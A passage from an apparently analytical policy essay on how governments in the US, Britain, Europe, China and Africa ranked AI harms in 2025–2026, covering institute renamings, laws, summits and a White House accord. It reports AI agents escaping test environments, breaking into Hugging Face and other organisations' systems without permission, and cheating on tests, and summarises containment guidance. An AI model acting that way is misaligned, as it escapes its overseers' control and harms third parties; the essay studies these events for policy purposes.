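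The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

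The centre still publishes, and in October and November it issued guidance on incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But the public learns how a model did from assessments, not from guidance to developers on running tests. The latest assessment among the centre's news items in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers a model released in June.

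OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so lobbying is a poor explanation for the shortage of money. The 2025 renaming didn't cut the budget either, at least on paper. Congress had given the old institute up to $10 million in 2024.

### "Super intelligence"

The centre's latest name, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", comes from a presidential order. President Trump complained in July 2025 that the name AI was "too 'artificial'", and in September 2026 he ran an online poll on alternatives (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). He announced the new term at the United Nations on 22 September. On 29 September he signed the order, which requires the executive branch, as far as the law permits, to use "super intelligence" and "SI" and not to acknowledge the old words.

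The order's stated reason is that official terms should reflect what the technology can do and the "limitless opportunities" it creates for Americans. This is a clear case of innovation framing, since even the technology's new name is meant to promote its benefits. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* also describes a race in which whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards.

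The new term also makes it harder to name a particular danger. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and much of the argument about extinction concerns such systems. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* keeps part of that distinction. It uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways, and "artificial intelligence" for everything from chess programs to spam filters. In federal documents, SI covers spam filters too, so an official who wants to write about AI that people can't control has to describe it at greater length.

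So far the order seems to have changed the centre's vocabulary more than its work. Its mandate still covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and still includes opposing burdensome foreign rules. For example, the company Scale AI released a chemistry test in October 2026 through a partnership that began in February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute, and continued through both name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that government officials chose chemistry as the subject.

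The test, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Few customers would complain about this sort of fault, and the public learned of it because a government office under an innovation mandate had helped to look for it, though Scale, which sells testing services, published the results.

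### Loss of control returns as an incident

Until the autumn of 2026, the US government did little work on loss of control. A week before the Alignment Project launched, the White House had called for research funding similar to Britain's, but CAISI had no such grant programme. It did publish a research post on AI agents that cheat on tests, a small alignment problem that is also a practical one for anyone who relies on the scores.

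NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so break the limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight. Incidents in which an attacker tricked the agent into the action don't count.

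Treating AI risk as a security problem usually involves an enemy, but two security agencies helped write this guidance on control incidents, which by definition have none. They could do so because a control incident has effects like a cyberattack's, even though nobody ordered it. Much of the advice comes from ordinary cybersecurity, such as giving AI agents no more access than they need, assuming they will find weak points, and being ready to shut them down.

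Other parts respond closely to what went wrong in July. The agencies tell companies to restrict communication between agents and to check that containment works before restarting any tests. They also want companies to give particular attention to any channel agents could use to copy model weights.

Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that these practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them. The practices also cover only containment, so a company could follow every one and still not know why its agents tried to break out. Britain's Alignment Project funds research on that question as well as on control.

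The attack on Hugging Face probably explains only some of the agencies' interest. Two months earlier, in May, NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, because the 2025 AI Action Plan had called for work on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. So a plan for winning a technological race allowed some work on misbehaving AI before any agent's escape had made the news.

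### Comparing the two

| Harm | American centre since June 2025 | British institute since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product failures | Report on monitoring AI after release | Little |
| Fraud and cyberattack | Tests of hacking ability, including in Chinese models | Tests of hacking ability; team on criminal misuse |
| Discrimination | Dropped | Dropped |
| Harm to children | Outside the mandate | Treated as a crime, mainly abuse images |
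| Misuse for weapons | Chemistry test; draft guidance on measuring AI's help | Tests of leading models |
| Alignment and loss of control | Voluntary guidance on containment | £27 million fund; tests of self-copying |

Discrimination lost the most attention at these two institutes, although critics of the innovation frame expect catastrophic risks to suffer most. Work on weapons continued through every change of name. The loss of bias work is consistent with the selection argument. The security frame did not protect that work either, because no foreign enemy is behind a biased system. Loss of control received more attention in Britain and, from a low starting point, in the United States.

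The two governments also dropped work on bias for partly separate reasons. American officials opposed fairness work on political grounds, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship had little to do with AI adoption. British ministers announced their change days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. If they dropped the work partly to please Washington, the two decisions are closer to a single case than to two independent ones.

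### Which explanation fits

The innovation frame alone can't explain why Britain did more on loss of control, because both governments used it, though they may have used it differently. In Britain, growth was an extra argument for research that the institute's scientists already wanted to do. In the United States, the centre put spreading AI through the economy first on its list of priorities, and opposing regulation abroad was one of its duties. This matches the difference between a weak and a strong form of the claim that safety is worth doing because it helps innovation.

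Britain and the United States also both framed AI safety as a security issue, but they worried about different threats. British officials classed alignment as a security problem early on. American officials mostly looked for threats from adversaries until American companies' own AI agents caused trouble.

Money explains much of the difference. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at October 2026 exchange rates, more than three times the American centre's annual budget. A small office has to choose what to work on, and one instructed to test for chemical and biological threats will do that first. But the United States chose the size of that budget and could easily afford a larger one. British ministers also started the Alignment Project while planning to hold the institute's own budget flat, so a tight budget didn't force them to abandon the subject.

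Leadership probably matters as well. Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute, and stayed through the renaming. Its directors can also address the head of government openly, as in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), which the prime minister's office published. The American institute's acting director also runs all of NIST, which leaves less time for a dispute about research priorities. The White House has also given some of the work to other agencies through a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of plans for deploying frontier models securely.

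The British institute's independence has limits too. It needs companies' consent to test their models before release, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, whatever its name. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Comparing two countries isn't enough to distinguish between four explanations, especially when the countries differ on nearly all of them. But the comparison does rule out a simple version of the critics' claim, because it shows that a government can take "safety" out of an institute's name, justify its work by growth, and still spend more on loss of control than before. Canada, a useful third case, kept the name AI Safety Institute and joined the British alignment project as a partner.

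## Which AI harms reached laws and agreements

An institute can study a danger without any company being required to prevent it. Laws create such requirements, and governments also sign declarations and voluntary accords in which they state what they expect of companies. These texts are a broader record than the work of two institutes because they come from dozens of countries and deal with every family of harm. Judging that record requires a ranking of the harms from a source other than those governments.

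### How experts rank the harms

The broadest such ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which had 272 participants from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, participants considered 24 risks. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to become within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Participants first assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and under that assumption they rated five risks as the most severe.

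| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Companies or states racing one another | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The organisers also listed misalignment separately, and participants gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

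Participants then imagined that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The figure for misalignment fell to 9%, and those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. The figures for environmental harm, for inequality and unemployment, and for concentration of power also stayed above 10%.

These probabilities are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk tend to worry about it, each participant rated only risks in their own field, and a $100 billion loss is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The order within the table also means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the fifth. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, no more than 27% chose any one risk. The study is still useful as a rough guide. A government that ignores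 weapons, cyberattacks and models with dangerous abilities is leaving out harms that specialists put near the top, though acting against disinformation is also worthwhile.

### What the summits named

The G7's 2023 code lists weapons and self-copying models, but its leaders' 2025 statement mentions neither. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) places this change in a longer history. The G7 countries began discussing AI regularly in 2016, and in 2018 their innovation ministers emphasised growth, trust and adoption, much as the 2025 statement does. Concern about risk grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

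On this account, 2023 and 2024 were the unusual years, and the innovation frame was the G7's normal way of talking about AI. But in their 2018 vision, the leaders also committed to encouraging companies to deal with safety, bias and misuse. The 2025 statement has much less about risk than the 2018 vision, so the G7 didn't simply return to its earlier position.

The international AI summits changed in a similar way. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, signed by 28 countries and the EU, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially from cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. Six months later in Seoul, ministers went further and named models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The Paris declaration of February 2025 dropped those warnings and covered the gap between rich and poor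 countries, the concentration of the AI market, the future of work and AI's energy use.

Judged by the Delphi study, Paris was better than its critics allowed. Its declaration covered concentration of power, unemployment and environmental harm, three of the five risks that experts expected to stay above 10% even with sensible precautions. Bletchley had focused on the other two. Remedies for the three harms covered in Paris are also hard to sell to customers, so the declaration does little to support the claim that talk of opportunity leaves room only for harms with a commercial remedy. It is good evidence that one set of serious harms can replace another when the hosts change.

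About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It treats secure and trustworthy AI as a basis for trust and for economic and social benefits, and does not warn of catastrophe, as Bletchley's declaration did. The milder text may explain the wider endorsement, since the United States and Britain had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

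Other bodies moved in the same direction. In 2024 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's dangers to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. In 2025 NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that this speed would bring some procurement risks. Kraus treats these as parts of one retreat, but they seem closer to several, because election disinformation, military procurement and loss of control have different opponents and victims.

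Then, on 9 November 2026, President Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, put safety back in the title with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

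### Europe's uneven delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on organisations that make or use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, where a biased or faulty system can keep someone from getting a job or a loan. It also imposes duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

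In 2025, most leading developers signed a code of practice that lists the risks they have to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation of people. The EU therefore has binding duties on several of the dangers the experts ranked near the top.

In November 2025, as part of its turn toward competitiveness, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to lighten the burden on companies. In 2026, lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. They kept the duties on the most capable models. They also used the omnibus to ban AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

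People who face discrimination by software lost at least sixteen months of protection, but nobody lost protection against catastrophic risks. Similarly, the British and American institutes stopped work on bias but continued work on weapons. One likely reason is that thousands of companies use hiring or lending software, so the duties on high-risk uses have many opponents, while perhaps a dozen developers are large enough to face the duties on systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a directive that would have made it easier for victims of almost every kind of AI harm to sue.

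### American states and their laws

American legislators have passed far more laws on deepfakes than on catastrophic risk. By mid-2025, 47 states had enacted laws on deepfakes, and more than half had rules about their use in elections. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. By the end of 2025, only California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Both had also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and several more states did so in 2026.

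These counts exaggerate the difference in priority. Most leading American developers are based in California, so one Californian law covers nearly all of them, but someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate could live in any state. Comparing what the laws require is more useful.

| Harm | Example of a binding rule | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act (US) | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
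| Harm to children | SB 243 (California) | Remind young users to take breaks from companion chatbots; have a plan for users who mention suicide |
| Discrimination | High-risk duties in the AI Act (EU), postponed | Check data for bias, keep records, let people oversee the system |
| Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents |

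SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the chance that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user, so the law explicitly covers loss of control. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from releasing a model it knows is dangerous, as long as the company is honest about its plan and follows it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for the developers subject to the law's main duties, since they have revenue of at least $500 million a year.

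Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Upadhyay and colleagues thought the bill failed because of the objection that safety hurts innovation. Newsom later signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. Both bills planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, so SB 53 probably became law because of its lighter duties rather than its offer to innovators.

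The federal government has ranked the harms more openly. In December 2025 President Trump, citing American leadership in AI, ordered officials to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome and to draft a national law to override them. He told them not to propose overriding state protections for children, an issue voters care about. He criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, and he made no exception for state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which left them open to challenge.

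Some developers would accept federal rules on catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that one frontier developer published in June 2026. The company wanted Congress to write the laws of California and New York, and Illinois bill SB 315, into federal law and then override the states. It also wanted a stronger federal testing centre to measure how far AI is improving itself. Companies prefer one rule to fifty, so the argument from certainty works here for the largest risks. That argument works here only because California and New York had already acted, since without their laws a federal rule would have added to the company's burden.

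### China and Africa

Chinese officials pair innovation with security instead of justifying one by the other. Their 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Security includes that of the government, so companies must stop their models from producing text that undermines state power. China has since required labels on AI-made content, and in December 2025 regulators published draft rules on chatbots with human-like personalities, partly to prevent emotional dependence. Loss of control appears in a national AI safety framework, but that framework is voluntary. China and the United States therefore have much the same arrangement, in which enforceable rules cover harms involving sexual images, children or forbidden speech, while the national government relies mostly on voluntary texts for the worst dangers.

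An exception is President Biden's understanding with Xi Jinping on limiting the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, since neither leader needed an argument about growth or trade to justify it.

The countries that have most emphasized catching up are in Africa. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of thirteen countries. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all thirteen strategies. Nigeria's government, for example, ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy.

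Attention to safety varied much more than attention to development, which every strategy stressed. The strategies of Nigeria and Morocco were rated high on safety, and those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania were rated low. The shared emphasis on development therefore can't explain why some governments wrote so much more about risk than others.

When African officials did name harms, they mostly named disinformation, bias, privacy violations, cyberattacks and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. The two researchers found little about "structural" risks, such as AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare or a few companies and states gaining too much power. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it discusses the power of technology platforms and foreign control of African data.

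They offer several reasons for the gap. Immediate harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. These harms also affect politicians directly. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, people spread doctored audio clips that stirred up ethnic tension. Officials whose countries have too few clinics and power stations may reasonably put off dealing with dangers that look distant. Africa also has only one member country in the international network of safety institutes.

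This evidence depends on two people's reading of official documents, and governments can do much less than their strategies promise. The comparison with Britain and the United States is still useful, because African governments stressed innovation as heavily as anyone and kept bias among the harms to address. If the innovation frame had removed bias from the work of the British and American institutes, it should have done the same in Africa.

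### Washington's own early access

The United States in 2026 is the hardest case for critics who say that putting innovation first pushes catastrophic risk aside. President Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order. The order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, summarises it as promoting innovation while protecting privacy and limiting discrimination and disruption to jobs. Trump's administration put innovation first, but it did more than Biden's to control frontier models.

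In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the policy that followed to that announcement. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI "innovation and security". The White House opens the order by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules, but the rest is about security. The order directs federal agencies to harden their computer systems and to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

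*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a May draft that allowed the government up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country the global leader in AI. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, which the president could not lawfully have imposed without authorization from Congress, according to the online law journal Just Security.

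The order covers one harm. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government tests only hacking ability, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order didn't require agencies to test whether a model could help make a pathogen. The 30-day period comes before a release, so the arrangement doesn't cover what models do inside the company developing them.

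Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods to other countries, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone.

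According to Anthropic's explanation, reported in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, officials were worried about a possible way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government didn't publish its directive. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Users began to get access back the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

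OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July. Two days later, agents that included a GPT-5.6 model began attacking Hugging Face. Officials had reviewed what customers might do with the model, but the attack came from an internal OpenAI test that involved no customers.

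Critics on different sides saw the arrangement as a licensing system. The Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only", partly because officials had kept its framework secret after finishing it in August. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's aims, had already described the June order in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as involuntary approval in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the system as arbitrary and after the fact. The risk consultancy RANE argued in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the controls threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

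RANE's objection is the usual argument against safety rules, and for almost three weeks it did not prevail. This is strong evidence that a government can describe its policy as putting innovation first and still interrupt a leading company's sales because of one severe danger. It is weaker evidence that such a government will deal with severe dangers in general, because officials never showed the public how serious the problem was, and a control designed to keep technology from foreigners does little about a model that nobody can control.

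### The September accord

A string of incidents brought loss of control to the White House's attention. Besides the escapes at OpenAI, Meta had disclosed that a model got out of its test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. In mid-September a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

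Amodei published a plan with steps of increasing difficulty. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and Altman promised to copy it. Governments, including China's, could agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release. The hardest step would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that a somewhat slower pace would give up little strategic advantage.

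On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that the models don't break into systems.
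2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord's choice of harms is nearly the opposite of what critics of the innovation frame predict. It covers alignment, weapons and models that break into other systems, but does not mention discrimination, privacy, children, jobs or disinformation. Few customers would pay extra for most of what it covers. Yet the accord was presented in the language of innovation. Trump praised the executives for technology that would bring "unbelievable growth", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported the accord together with his support for building data centres faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"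 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

The accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the agency that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Participants in the Delphi study had assigned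 developers and governments the main responsibility for almost every risk, and had judged users and the public the most exposed. In the September accord, developers and the government made promises to each other, but users and the public gained no right to enforce them.

The accord also shows which of Amodei's ideas suited the White House. It included outside checking by an auditor, but not the speed limit, coordination with other governments or compulsory testing. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was "a start".

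### Other causes

The Trump administration talked about innovation in much the same way from January 2025 to September 2026, but its treatment of frontier models changed a great deal, so the innovation frame can't explain the change. Incidents explain it best, because each step came soon after a specific worry. The order followed Mythos, the export controls followed a suspected weakness in Fable 5, and the accord followed the escapes. Similarly, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

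Elections also mattered. The 2024 presidential election explains much of the American retreat from safety, and some of the retreat elsewhere, because other leaders wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. According to Kraus, some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The administration's 2025 AI plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on AI risk. This partisan hostility explains the loss of work on bias in the United States better than the innovation frame does. It also fits the African evidence, because governments there used the innovation frame without the partisan quarrel. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Trump a reason to act. The accord came five weeks before the vote, when data centres faced opposition in both parties and voters were worried about AI.

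Lobbying is the strongest explanation for some European decisions. In 2022, France proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary rules instead. In between, Mistral raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Trump's return to office can't explain France's change of position, because it came later. But the lobbying only partly succeeded, since the duties on the most capable models stayed in the law even after the omnibus. In Washington, companies got most of the reduction they wanted in the government's early access period, which fell from 90 days to 30, but the government then imposed export controls that no company would have asked for.

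The administration's dispute with Anthropic may have played some part in those controls. The two had been fighting in court since February over the company's contracts with the Defense Department, which wanted to label Anthropic a risk to military supplies. However, officials then also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them, to limit GPT-5.6.

Rivalry with China is harder to separate from the innovation frame, because appeals to competitiveness are usually appeals to beat China. Kraus thinks the rivalry made governments more willing to innovate regardless of the consequences, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. In June 2026 the rivalry had the opposite effect. Officials gave less weight to RANE's point about Chinese sales than to their fear of what foreigners might do with Fable 5, so the security frame prevailed over the innovation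 frame.

The innovation frame explains the choice of remedies better than the choice of harms. The June order excluded licensing, the September accord set no limit on speed, and SB 53 requires openness but allows dangerous releases. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, ruling out regulation in principle led the White House to intervene company by company, without clear rules, which left the whole industry uncertain. By Abiri's argument from certainty, this would be bad for innovation as well as safety.

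Company lobbying could explain most of these omissions, but it doesn't explain the missing limit on the speed of development well. Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development two weeks earlier. They may have expected nothing to come of it, and each wanted the others to slow down too, a problem that a government could have solved by limiting all of them. The administration didn't want to lose its lead over China, and a limit on speed, unlike the other remedies, can't be presented as a way to move faster.

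## Whether attention to one harm takes it from another

The White House accord of September 2026 covered weapons and loss of control but left out discrimination, children and jobs. The signatories could have added a paragraph on children without deleting the one on weapons, so the omission doesn't show that one harm displaced another. Attention to one harm takes from another only when both depend on the same limited resource, such as public concern, news coverage, legislators' time or research money. Some of these are much scarcer than others.

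### Four things harms compete for

Public concern is the easiest to increase. Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear reduces an old one. Sisco and colleagues tested this during the coronavirus pandemic, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). People who grew more worried about the virus didn't worry less about climate change, though climate change did get less attention.

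News coverage is more limited. A half-hour television bulletin is the same length however much happens. Websites can publish any number of articles, but their readers have no more time to read them. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or another big story. The victims needed help just as much, so the most likely explanation is that other news displaced coverage of the disaster. This is strong evidence that coverage of one subject can reduce both the attention and the public money another receives.

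Legislators' time is nearly fixed. Members of the 2023–24 US Congress introduced more than 15,000 bills and passed fewer than 300. Committees can work on many subjects at once, so one committee's hearing on chatbots needn't delay another's hearing on bioweapons. But bills that leave committee compete for time in the full House or Senate and for the help of party leaders.

Research money is fixed within a budget year but can grow a lot over several. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, got a large addition to its flat budget in October 2026. Companies and charities can add money sooner, as OpenAI did for the Alignment Project. Trained people are harder to find than money, because an expert on biological weapons, for example, takes years to train. An office as small as the American centre probably has to drop some work whenever it takes up a new subject.

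Arguments about displacement also get confused because some people measure a harm's share of attention and others measure the total. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles about AI a month, four of them about loss of control. A year later it publishes 30 a month, six of them about loss of control. The share has fallen from 40% to 20% because coverage of other harms grew faster, but the newspaper now publishes 50% more articles about loss of control.

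*Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that talk of extinction probably didn't take resources from present harms in 2023. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing that year after the release of ChatGPT, so every harm could get more attention and resources at once. A year of falling interest or shrinking budgets would be a better test.

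### Whether one worry reduces another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

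The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the last, though the 0.12 increase could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and that present harms were more likely.

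One result fits the complaint. In the experiment that included Britons, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for testing so many, this result fell just short of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the last, larger experiment. That makes chance the likelier explanation, but the last experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements.

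*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, concludes that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. Participants read five headlines once, answered questions straight afterwards, and were not asked to divide a budget.

There is also the opposite worry that the innovation frame's focus on marketable harms and benefits makes people care less about catastrophe. The experiments included groups that could help test this, but the article reports estimated effects only for the extinction headlines.

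Other research suggests that people's views on extinction are fairly settled. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more of society's resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. A government that spent some money on this work, but less than on health or schools, would be doing roughly what these people wanted.

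### Which harms people will act on

People can worry about a harm without acting on it, and politicians mostly notice those who act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested which AI harms lead people to act. In its funding proposal, published by Manifund as *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to split participants among eight conditions and measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. It acknowledged that a message that works in a survey may fail elsewhere.

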